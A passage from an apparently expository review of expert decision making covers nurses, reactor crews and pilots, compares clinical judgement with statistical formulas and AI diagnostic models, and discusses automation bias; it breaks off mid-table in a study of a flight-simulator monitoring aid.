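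Researchers ask about particular cases because people are bad at explaining their decisions in general terms. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used this approach with 19 nurses at three hospitals. Each nurse described a baby who had developed necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20–40% of the babies who get it. The interviewer drew up a timeline and asked what the nurse had noticed and suspected at each point. The early signs are hard to interpret because almost every baby in intensive care eventually shows some of them. For example, nurses mentioned a swelling belly at 29% of the points when they were least concerned and at 19% of the points when they were most concerned.

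Militello combined the interviews into three rules:

1. One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, make the nurse suspect the disease and look for more signs.
2. Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually make the nurse call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
3. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, makes the nurse call a doctor immediately.

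Counting signs in this way resembles tallying, one of Gigerenzer's heuristics. But the nurses also searched the baby's chart for harmless explanations and considered what they should see next if the disease was developing, both of which take deliberate thought. The rules summarise what the whole group said, so perhaps no individual nurse follows them exactly.

Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to use different strategies from the five less experienced ones, but found few differences. She suggests that two years of nursing, which all five had, may be enough to learn the strategies. The comparison could also easily have missed a real difference, because one group had only five people. And nurses who describe the same strategy can differ greatly in how well they apply it.

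Neither study shows how often the nurses' suspicions were right. Both have the same weaknesses as the interviews with fire commanders. Knowing how a case ended affects how people remember it, and interviewers mostly hear about hunches that were right. Militello reduced the second problem by also asking for a false alarm and a missed case, but one example of each does not show how common they are.

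Similar evidence exists for adult wards. Many hospitals have a rapid response team that staff call when a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, cross set limits. Some also let nurses call the team simply because they are worried. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what causes this worry and found 37 signs, grouped under ten headings. Most were signs a nurse could name, such as noisy breathing, new pain, restlessness or clammy skin. In 11 studies, nurses also reported knowing that something was wrong without being able to say why.

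All 11 of those studies relied at least partly on qualitative methods such as interviews. Five other studies analysed actual calls to the response team, and none listed knowing without a reason. Nurses may feel they need a concrete reason before they call, or they may give one afterwards for the record. Worry sometimes came before any change in vital signs, but several studies linked it to changes too small to meet the criteria for a call. Much of what nurses call intuition may therefore be recognising small signs that do not meet the hospital's thresholds. Douw and colleagues did not measure how often worried nurses were right, and considered it unclear whether letting nurses call on worry alone improves patients' outcomes.

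### Working out what is wrong

In a reactor control room, alarms usually make it obvious that something is wrong, but finding the cause is difficult. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether crews need to understand an emergency or can just follow the procedures step by step. They ran two kinds of emergency on the training simulators of two plants. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, usually with four or five members, and the researchers analysed 38 runs. They filmed the crews and took it as evidence of reasoning when operators did something the current step did not call for, such as checking a gauge in search of an explanation.

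In one emergency, water leaked from the high-pressure reactor cooling system into a low-pressure system that removes leftover heat. A relief valve sent the water to a tank inside the containment building. The tank burst, setting off radiation alarms. This looked like an ordinary leak inside the building, and the procedures led crews to treat it as one. Meanwhile, pressure in the low-pressure system rose until part of it broke.

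In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, so the reactor could no longer get rid of its heat in the normal way. The procedure told the crew to open a relief valve and close it again. The valve then showed as closed but kept leaking. The leak lowered the pressure in the reactor, but so did the crew's efforts to restore the water supply, because they cooled the reactor. The crew had to judge whether the pressure was falling more than those efforts alone would cause.

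The researchers designed each version so that the procedures would not be enough:

| Emergency | Plant | Where the procedures fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Leak into the low-pressure system | 1 | One step told crews to find and isolate the leak, but not how |
| Leak into the low-pressure system | 2 | A procedure for this leak existed, but several crews could not reach it by following the steps |
| Lost water supply, never restored | 1 | No guidance on the leaking valve, and only a vague caution about when to start a safety system |
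| Lost water supply, later restored | 2 | Crews returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut off the water again |

Noticing a relevant alarm early made diagnosis much easier. When Plant 1's crews faced the leak, an alarm for the low-pressure system sounded among many others shortly before the reactor shut down. Five of the 11 crews noticed it and checked that system's instruments, and four of those five identified a problem there early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four identified the problem only after a phone call from the building where the pipe had broken, when it was too late to isolate the leak.

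Eight of the 11 crews eventually worked out what had happened, finding a single explanation for the symptoms inside and outside containment. Two others concluded that there were two separate leaks. Five crews began with an implausible explanation, and three of them replaced it with a better one proposed by a different crew member. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that a crew can correct a mistake that its members might not have corrected alone.

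Crews also caught their own errors. In three of the 20 runs of the water-supply emergency, a crew missed an instruction to switch to another procedure. Each crew realised this two steps later, when they reached a step to confirm an automatic action that they knew was not needed. They could catch the error only because they understood the situation well enough to see that the step did not fit.

Deliberation did not always produce a good decision. When the water supply was never restored, the crews had to consider whether to start safety injection, which pumps water into the reactor. Injection would counter the effects of the leaking valve but could delay the return of normal cooling. The written caution allowed them to start it if conditions got worse. Six of the eight crews discussed starting it or going straight to an emergency cooling method that includes it, and four of them decided against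 it because they found no explicit instruction to do so. Few crews showed signs of weighing the advantages against the disadvantages. At Plant 2, two crews with a leaking valve attributed the symptoms to their own cooling of the reactor and wrongly decided they did not need safety injection.

In each version at least one crew, or about 10%, failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues point out that crews who followed the procedures by rote would still have eventually reached steps that prevented severe core damage, although conditions would have become considerably worse first. The study is therefore good evidence that understanding helps crews respond earlier, but not that the procedures would have failed to protect the core. The 10% is a poor estimate of how often crews misunderstand emergencies in general, because the researchers chose these emergencies for their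 difficulty.

The method probably exaggerates how much of the crews' thinking was deliberate, because the researchers assumed that nobody had noticed a reading unless someone mentioned it. An operator who recognised a pattern and silently looked at the right gauge would have left much less evidence than one who argued about it.

Crews that handled the emergencies better also received higher ratings for communication, coordination and adaptability. But Roth gave all the ratings herself after preparing the transcripts, so she knew how well each crew had done. The researchers recommended repeating the analysis with more raters.

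### Pressing on with the plan

The US National Transportation Safety Board analysed 37 airline accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause, and concluded that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin (1998) examined those cases in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* and found that crews had commonly continued with their original plan when conditions suggested changing it. For example, a crew might continue a landing when it would have been safer to climb away and try again.

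Orasanu and Martin suggest four possible reasons. Conditions may worsen gradually, so no single cue clearly shows that a change is needed. Crews may underestimate the risk. They may want to arrive on time or avoid looking timid to other pilots. They may also fail to think through what will happen next, especially under stress, which reduces working memory.

Experience can make the second of these problems worse. A pilot who has often landed safely in bad weather at a particular airport will expect to do so again, and will usually be right. Orasanu and Martin cite a study of mid-air collisions, which tend to involve experienced pilots. The study concluded that many uneventful flights had taught these pilots to stop scanning the sky.

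However, accident files cannot show how dangerous it is to continue. Suppose crews make 10,000 approaches in poor weather, continuing 9,000 and abandoning 1,000, and one flight in 1,000 crashes whichever choice the crew makes. Nine of the ten crashes will involve a crew that continued, even though continuing was no more dangerous than abandoning the approach. To compare the two choices, researchers would also need to know about the flights that landed safely. Orasanu and Martin recognise the problem and propose looking for the same patterns in reports of incidents that did not end in an accident.

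Investigators also know how each flight ended, and may wrongly call a decision bad because a crash followed it. The outcome is an unreliable measure of a decision, since a crash can follow a good one and another safeguard can make up for a poor one. Orasanu and Martin therefore distinguish misreading a situation from choosing the wrong response to it. A misreading is easier to establish, because there is usually a fact about what was wrong with the aircraft or how much time was left. A wrong response is clear when a rule prescribes what to do, such as not taking off overweight, but much less clear when a crew must choose between an airport with repair facilities and one with better connections for the passengers. Anyone who scores pilots against a decision aid will have the same difficulty, and will probably find diagnoses easier to score than choices.

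### Does more deliberation help?

The experiments give only limited support to the idea that telling experts to think more reduces errors that may come from failing to think again.

Researchers usually test intuition by comparing it with an answer that someone else has calculated. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) instead compared expert highway engineers' intuitive judgements with judgements the same engineers had reached by analysis, and scored both for accuracy. The engineers judged the appearance, safety and traffic capacity of roads. Each task came in three forms, designed to encourage intuition, analysis or a mixture. The group reported in a 1987 article that the way the information was displayed shifted the engineers' thinking in the intended direction.

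The engineers' intuitive and mixed judgements were often more accurate than their analytical ones. Analysis occasionally produced very large errors, as Hammond's theory predicts, but these did not fully explain why it did worse. Accuracy also depended partly on whether an engineer's way of thinking suited the task. These results are strong evidence that analysis is not always better, even for experts, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because the engineers were in no danger and the roads did not change while they were thinking.

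Telling doctors to take their time has also made little difference to their accuracy. In a 2014 experiment, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told one group of residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to diagnose written cases quickly but without mistakes, and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right. Extra time may help more on a ward, where a doctor can use it to examine the patient again or order a test.

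Reflection seems more useful when there is a particular mistake to correct. In an experiment that Sílvia Mamede and colleagues published in 2010, residents saw cases that resembled ones they had recently worked on but had different diagnoses. The resemblance misled the second-year residents, and they did better when they went back over the evidence systematically. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, a structured review at least makes the doctor look for findings that do not fit the initial diagnosis.

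For pilots, experience may matter more than the method they use to gather information. Wiggins and Bollwerk (2006), in *Heuristic-based information acquisition and decision making among pilots*, taught pilots three methods for choosing between options on a computer during a simulated flight. When the pilots then chose a method for a further problem, most preferred elimination by aspects, in which a person takes one requirement at a time and discards every option that fails it. For example, a pilot choosing an airport might first rule out those beyond the aircraft's range, then those with too short a runway. Pilots' experience with the type of task predicted whether they found the best option, but the method they used did not. However, the pilots chose their own method, so each may have picked the one that suited them. Assigning the methods at random would have been a fairer test.

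A more recent simulator study found that pilots who are good at checking their first answers also tend to make better decisions. Dolan (2024), in *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies*, reports that Mohan and colleagues had 104 pilots from one airline deal with an engine failure and a loss of instruments at a high-altitude airport. The pilots had to decide whether to continue, divert or turn back, and trained examiners graded their decisions. The pilots then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem.

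Pilots with higher scores on the test made better decisions on average. Pilots with more flying hours also did better, especially if their test scores were low, so experience may partly make up for a weaker habit of reflection. This is some of the best evidence that deliberation helps pilots, but it is indirect. The test measures how people handle puzzles, and a pilot who does well on it may also know more or learn faster. A high score does not show whether the pilot deliberated during the engine failure or recognised what to do immediately. Decisions were best at moderate workload and worse when the workload was excessive, which is consistent with pilots needing spare attention to think.

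### How experts move between recognition and deliberation

Experts in these studies usually use both heuristics and deliberation, often within the same case. They rely mainly on recognition when the situation is familiar and they can see or hear the important cues. This is how a nurse knows that a baby is unwell, or a fire commander knows what to try. Experts deliberate more when they have to connect symptoms from several systems, when two goals conflict, or when something unexpected happens.

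People seem to switch mainly because they observe something unexpected. The reactor crews that noticed the early alarm looked for its cause, and the crews that skipped an instruction found their mistake when a later step made no sense. This fits De Neys's view that competing intuitions set off deliberation. It also helps explain why pilots press on with a plan. If the weather worsens slowly, no single change prompts the crew to reconsider.

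Experts also move from deliberation to routine responses. Once a reactor crew has worked out that a tank has burst, they expect the next radiation alarm and can deal with it without much thought. This saves time if their diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, they may explain away a symptom that should have made them reconsider, as crews did when they attributed the effects of a leaking valve to cooling.

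These shifts make it hard to label a whole decision as intuitive or analytical. Hamm (1985), a member of Hammond's group, therefore set out to track experts' thinking from moment to moment within a task. Response times are a poor substitute for such tracking. Some reactor crews took a long time to find the leak because they had missed an alarm, not because they thought about it for longer. A quick response can come from a plan that the crew discussed before the flight.

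None of these studies shows what share of experts' decisions come from recognition or deliberation, and the share would probably differ between a quiet ward and a failing reactor. The choice of cases therefore strongly affects how experts compare with a decision aid. Experts will look better if most of the cases are familiar than if many are designed to mislead. Written cases also don't test much of what the nurses in these studies were good at, because the writer has already decided which signs are worth mentioning.

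## Experts and formulas judging the same cases

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. In this design, researchers take past cases with known outcomes and give an expert and a formula the same facts about each one. Both predict the outcome, and the researchers check which is right more often, which they can do without knowing how the expert thinks.

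Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas on the same cases. In most of them, clinical psychologists predicted outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein note that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Some of their larger leads were in diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts and job turnover. Clinicians did relatively badly when the information included an interview.

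Performing as well as an expert is a good result for a formula meant to replace the expert, since the formula is usually cheaper. Equal performance is much less informative about a decision aid, whose value depends partly on whether it makes mistakes on the same patients as the doctor.

We also can't tell from the 136 studies whether the formulas beat heuristics or deliberation. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, which includes both snap judgements and hour-long case conferences.

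### Why a copy of the expert can beat the expert

Psychologists analyse these contests with the lens model, so named because the judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. It splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

All five quantities are correlations, for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
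- Re is environmental predictability, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
- Rs is consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's own predictions.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that adding up the cues would miss, such as two symptoms that matter only in combination.

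If Re is 0.8, G is 0.9, Rs is 0.7 and C is zero, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If the judge applied the same weights with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.72, even though the judge had learned nothing new about the cases.

This suggests that a researcher could improve on an expert by working out the weights that best reproduce the expert's judgements, then using those weights in the expert's place. This requires no data on outcomes. The copy loses whatever the expert gained through C, but fatigue and distraction don't affect it. In the example, the expert would beat the copy only if C were above 0.5.

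Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their own judgments. The psychologists had judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they modeled. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

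The average psychologist's judgements correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the average model's 0.31. Goldberg's figures for the typical psychologist explain this small margin: G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's perfect consistency raised the correlation by about 0.07, but leaving out what the psychologist had seen beyond the weighted sum lowered it by nearly 0.05. So the psychologists did have some real insight of that kind, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this insight added.

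Goldberg used only patients with a clear diagnosis of one condition or the other. Clinicians may need their insight most for the patients he left out.

Kahneman and Klein think that random variation in people's judgements is the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result. They cite a later meta-analysis of 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), which found that consistency accounted for much of the formulas' advantage. But Rs is an imperfect measure of consistency. An expert who applied take-the-best the same way every time would be perfectly consistent, but a weighted sum might reproduce their answers badly, and Rs would then be below 1. A more direct test is to show experts the same case twice without telling them and see whether they give the same answer.

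### Equal weights

Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that an expert's weights are mostly not valuable, even if copying them works. He and Bernard Corrigan put the cues on a common scale, made sure each one pointed in the right direction, and chose the weights at random. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
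|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, and equal weights beat both every time. Regression, which fits its weights to outcomes, was clearly best only for the psychiatric patients, where it had 861 cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights.

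The weights matter so little because differently weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is higher still if the cues are positively related, as medical signs of the same illness often are.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. His best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded its features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were essentially unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

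The formula in these comparisons usually depends on expertise too. Someone had to decide which features of a biopsy to record, and had to recognise them under a microscope. A hospital that used the regression would still need pathologists to supply its inputs.

Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were correct for 74% of the firms, and the models of their judgments were correct for 72%. Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios had a few extreme values. At first, 77% of the officers had been more accurate than their models, but after he rescaled those ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers. The way the data are prepared can therefore change whether a person or a formula does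 better. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, did better than either, with 80% correct.

### Where formulas have the advantage

Kahneman and Klein argue that such results do not show that experts are inept. They point out that the studies contain no evidence of clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. In their view, formulas clearly outperform people in two very different kinds of environment.

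Kahneman and Klein describe two situations in which algorithms outperform people. In the first, validity is very low, as in predicting which borrowers will default, a task they think lenders were right to hand over to algorithms. In the second, validity is very high, so both the person and the algorithm are nearly always right, but the person's attention occasionally lapses. Their example is the automatic trains at airports.

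Between these extremes, an expert with good feedback has a better chance of matching a formula. Much of medicine probably falls in this range, which may be one reason nearly half of the studies Grove reviewed found no clear difference.

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using an algorithm:

1. The designers are confident that they have the right list of variables.
2. They have a reliable, measurable outcome to predict.
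3. They have a body of similar cases.
4. The benefits justify the cost.
5. Conditions are unlikely to change enough to make the algorithm obsolete.

Developers of a sepsis model can draw on millions of hospital records, but doctors disagree about who has sepsis. A formula for diagnosing reactor accidents would have the opposite problem, since investigators can usually establish what broke but there have been very few accidents. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, largely avoids the need for past cases because its designers could calculate from range and closing speed when two aircraft will meet.

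Kahneman and Klein say that even a good algorithm needs supervision because conditions change. They add that people tend to become less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions, so they may supervise it poorly.

### Three questions about chest pain

A formula can also be simple enough to use from memory. In a hospital in rural Michigan, doctors were sending about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, and sent those who were not having a heart attack about as often as those who were. Lee Green and David Mehr first tried to help them with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a card listing about 50 probabilities. The doctor looked up the patient's combination of symptoms and electrocardiogram results to find the chance of acute heart disease.

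In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), Green and Mehr gave residents the cards in some weeks and took them away in others. They expected better decisions in the weeks with cards, but admission rates were similar with and without them. Decisions had already improved before the trial began, once the residents heard the instrument explained.

Green and Mehr suspected that the residents had learned which cues mattered and no longer needed the probabilities. The residents may also have been more careful because they knew that someone was studying their admissions. Green and Mehr turned the first idea into a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which every question can end the search:

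```
Has the ST segment of the electrocardiogram changed?
 ├─ Yes → coronary care
 └─ No  → Is chest pain the main complaint?
           ├─ No  → ordinary bed
           └─ Yes → Is any one of five other signs present?
                     ├─ Yes → coronary care
                     └─ No  → ordinary bed
```

The ST segment is part of the heartbeat's electrical trace and often shifts during a heart attack. The other signs include a previous heart attack. The tree never weighs one sign against another, so a patient whose ST segment has changed goes to coronary care even if everything else looks reassuring.

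On the hospital's own patients, the tree identified more of the heart attacks than the doctors had and assigned far fewer of the other patients to coronary care. It also did somewhat better than the predictive instrument, which used more information. The gap between the tree and the doctors was large enough to be convincing, but the tree's lead over the instrument is weak evidence because a small hospital has few heart attack patients, and different results for one or two of them could have reversed it.

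The order of the exits sets the balance between missed heart attacks and needless admissions to coronary care. In this tree the first exit leads to coronary care, which makes a missed heart attack less likely. If the first two questions could send patients only to an ordinary bed, a patient would need all three signs to reach coronary care. There would then be fewer needless admissions but more missed heart attacks. A designer who chooses the exits is therefore setting a threshold, as a health system does when it chooses the score that triggers a sepsis alert.

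Later tests suggest that such trees are usually about as accurate as statistical models, not more accurate. With one tree for children with pneumonia, the doctor checks only whether the child has had a fever for more than two days and is over three years old. If both are true, the doctor considers a macrolide, an antibiotic that works against a particular group of bacteria. The tree identified 72% of the children at high risk of infection with these bacteria, and a scoring system based on regression identified 75%. In 2008, Laura Martignon, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Jan Woike compared trees with more complex methods on 30 data sets. The complex methods were much more accurate on the cases they had learned from, but only slightly more accurate on new cases.

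*Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* describes another simple rule, which doctors used for cardiac patients in an emergency department. Of the patients who turned out to have no major complications, doctors sent 36% to a less intensive unit with the rule, compared with 21% before. Of those who did have complications, 94% went to a unit that could monitor them closely, compared with 89% before. The gain in efficiency is fairly clear, although other things may have changed between the two periods. The safety figures are very weak evidence because the earlier period had only nine patients with complications.

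### Several experts instead of one

Most of these studies compare a formula with one person working alone, but hospitals can ask several people. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, and the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. This was higher than the typical psychologist (0.28) and the typical model of a single psychologist (0.31), but lower than a simple formula based on past diagnoses (0.44). A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse than the averaged ratings, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best single psychologist reached 0.39, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify that person without knowing the diagnoses.

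Averaging experts' estimates reduces the errors that differ from one expert to the next but not the errors they share. Suppose each doctor's estimates have a variance of 9, and all the doctors have the same bias of 2. One doctor's expected squared error is 2² + 9, or 13. For the average of ten independent doctors, it is 4 + 0.9, or 4.9. Adding more doctors would bring it closer to 4 but not below, because they all share the same bias.

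Pooling opinions can make diagnosis much more accurate. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2019) combined the independent opinions of doctors and medical students who had worked on cases online. Individuals listed the right diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for groups of nine. An AI model that is more accurate than the average doctor may therefore still be less accurate than nine average doctors combined. Most hospitals couldn't ask nine doctors about every patient, but they could do so for hard cases.

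The experts don't deliberate when their opinions are pooled in this way. When a panel talks, one member can point out something the others overlooked, as happened in some of the reactor crews. But the members' errors are no longer independent, and a confident senior doctor can lead everyone to the same mistake. Meehl stopped attending case conferences partly because he was annoyed by how uncritically clinicians relied on their intuition.

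Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google (2018) compared voting with discussion as ways to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Three retinal specialists graded each photograph separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Where the consensus differed from the earlier majority vote, the most common reason (36%) was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Discussion could plausibly correct this error, since one specialist can point to a bulge and the others can look again. But Krause and colleagues treated the consensus as the correct answer, so their study could not have found that discussion made the grades worse.

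Evaluators often use an expert panel as the reference standard when no test can settle the diagnosis. This can understate the accuracy of an aid that is better than the panel. Suppose the panel is right about 90% of patients and the aid about 95%, and their mistakes are independent. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the panel and the aid agree when both are right (85.5%) or both are wrong (0.5%), so the aid scores 86%. A doctor who is right about 90% of patients but makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel scores 100%. The problem is worst when the panel and the doctor trained in the same place or follow the same guideline.

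### AI models and physicians

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that medical AI has had many of its successes with images, such as photographs of skin and retinas. A model can often judge an image without knowing much else about the patient. Doctors are also good at judging images, making errors in about 1–2% of cases in visual specialties, compared with around 15% in many other areas of medicine.

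More recent comparisons use language models and give them whole cases. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients who consulted either a doctor or an AI model by text chat, without knowing which. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, used difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with a short description and had to ask for each further fact or test. The 2025 version of *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, included a test on records of real emergency patients in Boston.

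| Study | Cases | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 159 scenarios played by actors | 20 primary care doctors | Specialists rated the AI higher on 30 of 32 measures, and it diagnosed more accurately |
| Nori and colleagues | 304 published cases, of which the doctors saw 56 | 21 doctors in the US and UK | AI system up to 85.5% correct, doctors 20% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Nearly 80 emergency patients | 2 attending physicians | At triage, AI right or very close in about two-thirds of cases, the physicians in about half |

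The 20% in the Microsoft study is not a fair estimate of how well doctors diagnose. The doctors were generalists facing cases that hospitals would normally send to specialists, and they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines. Every case also had an unusual diagnosis. A system that suggests rare diseases too readily would do well on such cases but could do a lot of harm in an ordinary clinic, where most patients have something common or nothing serious.

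The system also simulated deliberation by having a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom kept a list of possible diagnoses while another argued against the leading one. At a setting that got about 80% of the cases right, its tests cost about $2,400 per case, compared with nearly $3,000 for the human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, was almost as accurate, but its tests cost about $7,850 per case. The panel therefore seems to have helped mainly by avoiding unnecessary tests.

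Tu's doctors were at a disadvantage too, because few of them normally see patients by text chat. The Boston comparison is the most persuasive of the three because the model read the same raw records as the physicians, and two other physicians scored the answers without knowing which were the model's. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the records held the least information. But the study compared it with only two physicians, at one hospital. All three studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they probably understate what AI can now do.

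### What the written case leaves out

The Boston physicians worked from the records without seeing the patients. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, presumably because it drew their attention to signs they might have missed. Experienced doctors were less accurate whenever they got the list, even if they saw the photograph afterwards. The list seems to have disrupted their own way of looking by giving irrelevant signs the same prominence as relevant ones.

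A written case can therefore handicap the expert while giving the formula its ideal input, but it can also handicap both. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients who have identical readings at a particular moment, although one is recovering and ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need intensive care. A model given only those readings must make the same prediction for both. A nurse who had been on the ward all day would know which patient was recovering.

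Past records can also give the model an unfair advantage. Researchers commonly let a model use a laboratory result from the time of the blood draw, even though the result was not available until later.

### Patients nobody tested

Meehl's design requires knowing how each case turned out, and whether anyone finds out often depends on what the expert decided. Suppose 1,000 patients come in with chest pain and 100 have a blocked artery. The doctors test 300 of the patients and find 80 of the blockages. Nobody tests the other 700, so 20 blockages go unrecorded. The doctors' true sensitivity is 80%, but it would be calculated as 100% because the records include only the 80 blockages they found.

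Suppose a formula flags 15 of the 20 patients whom the doctors missed. If the researchers count untested patients as healthy, the 15 correct warnings count as false alarms. If they leave untested patients out, the study omits the warnings. Either way, the results don't show the formula's benefit for the patients it could have helped most. Leaving out untested patients can also favour the formula, which may look accurate on the 300 tested patients because the doctors had already screened out the kind of patient it tends to get wrong.

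Treatment causes a similar problem. If a doctor foresees a cardiac arrest and prevents it, the record shows no arrest, so the doctor's correct prediction looks wrong. An expert's action can also make a prediction come true, as it did for the physician who spread typhoid. In a milder example from Dawes, an admissions officer takes credit for a student who did well because the course was good.

Researchers can reduce the problem by following every patient, tested or not, for some weeks and recording later heart attacks. This works for conditions that eventually become apparent. For a condition that may clear up unnoticed, they have to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would otherwise send home, which costs money and exposes some people to tests they don't need.

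These comparisons don't measure what happens when experts can see the formula's answer. Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever outperformed Goldberg's formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis. But a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and then stopped using it, because the staff could see that it sometimes made obvious errors.

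## Experiments in which the aid is sometimes wrong

The staff in Ann Arbor at least noticed some of the formula's mistakes. More worryingly, people may miss an aid's mistakes, or notice them and follow the aid anyway. Researchers test for this by giving people an aid designed to be wrong in some cases and, ideally, comparing them with a group that has no aid.

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani tested how pilots respond to wrong advice from an electronic checklist. One engine caught fire during a simulated flight, and the checklist advised the pilots to shut down the other one, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, and that 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Since the emergency was confusing enough to mislead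 a quarter of pilots without the electronic checklist, its faulty advice accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Neither figure shows whether pilots are better off with an electronic checklist overall, because both leave out the flights on which it is right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later simulation in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. The questionnaire alone would not have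 revealed how much they relied on the alert in flight.

Automation bias of this sort leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice although other information contradicts it, as these pilots did. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Both terms apply only when better information was available, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that nothing in the cockpit contradicts has not made a commission error.

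### One hundred events, with and without an aid

A fair test of an aid has to measure both how much it helps and how much it harms people's performance. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that did both. Eighty students each spent just over an hour on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. The map and gauges produced 100 events in all.

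Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who kept checking both could have caught all 12 failures.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
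|---|---|---|
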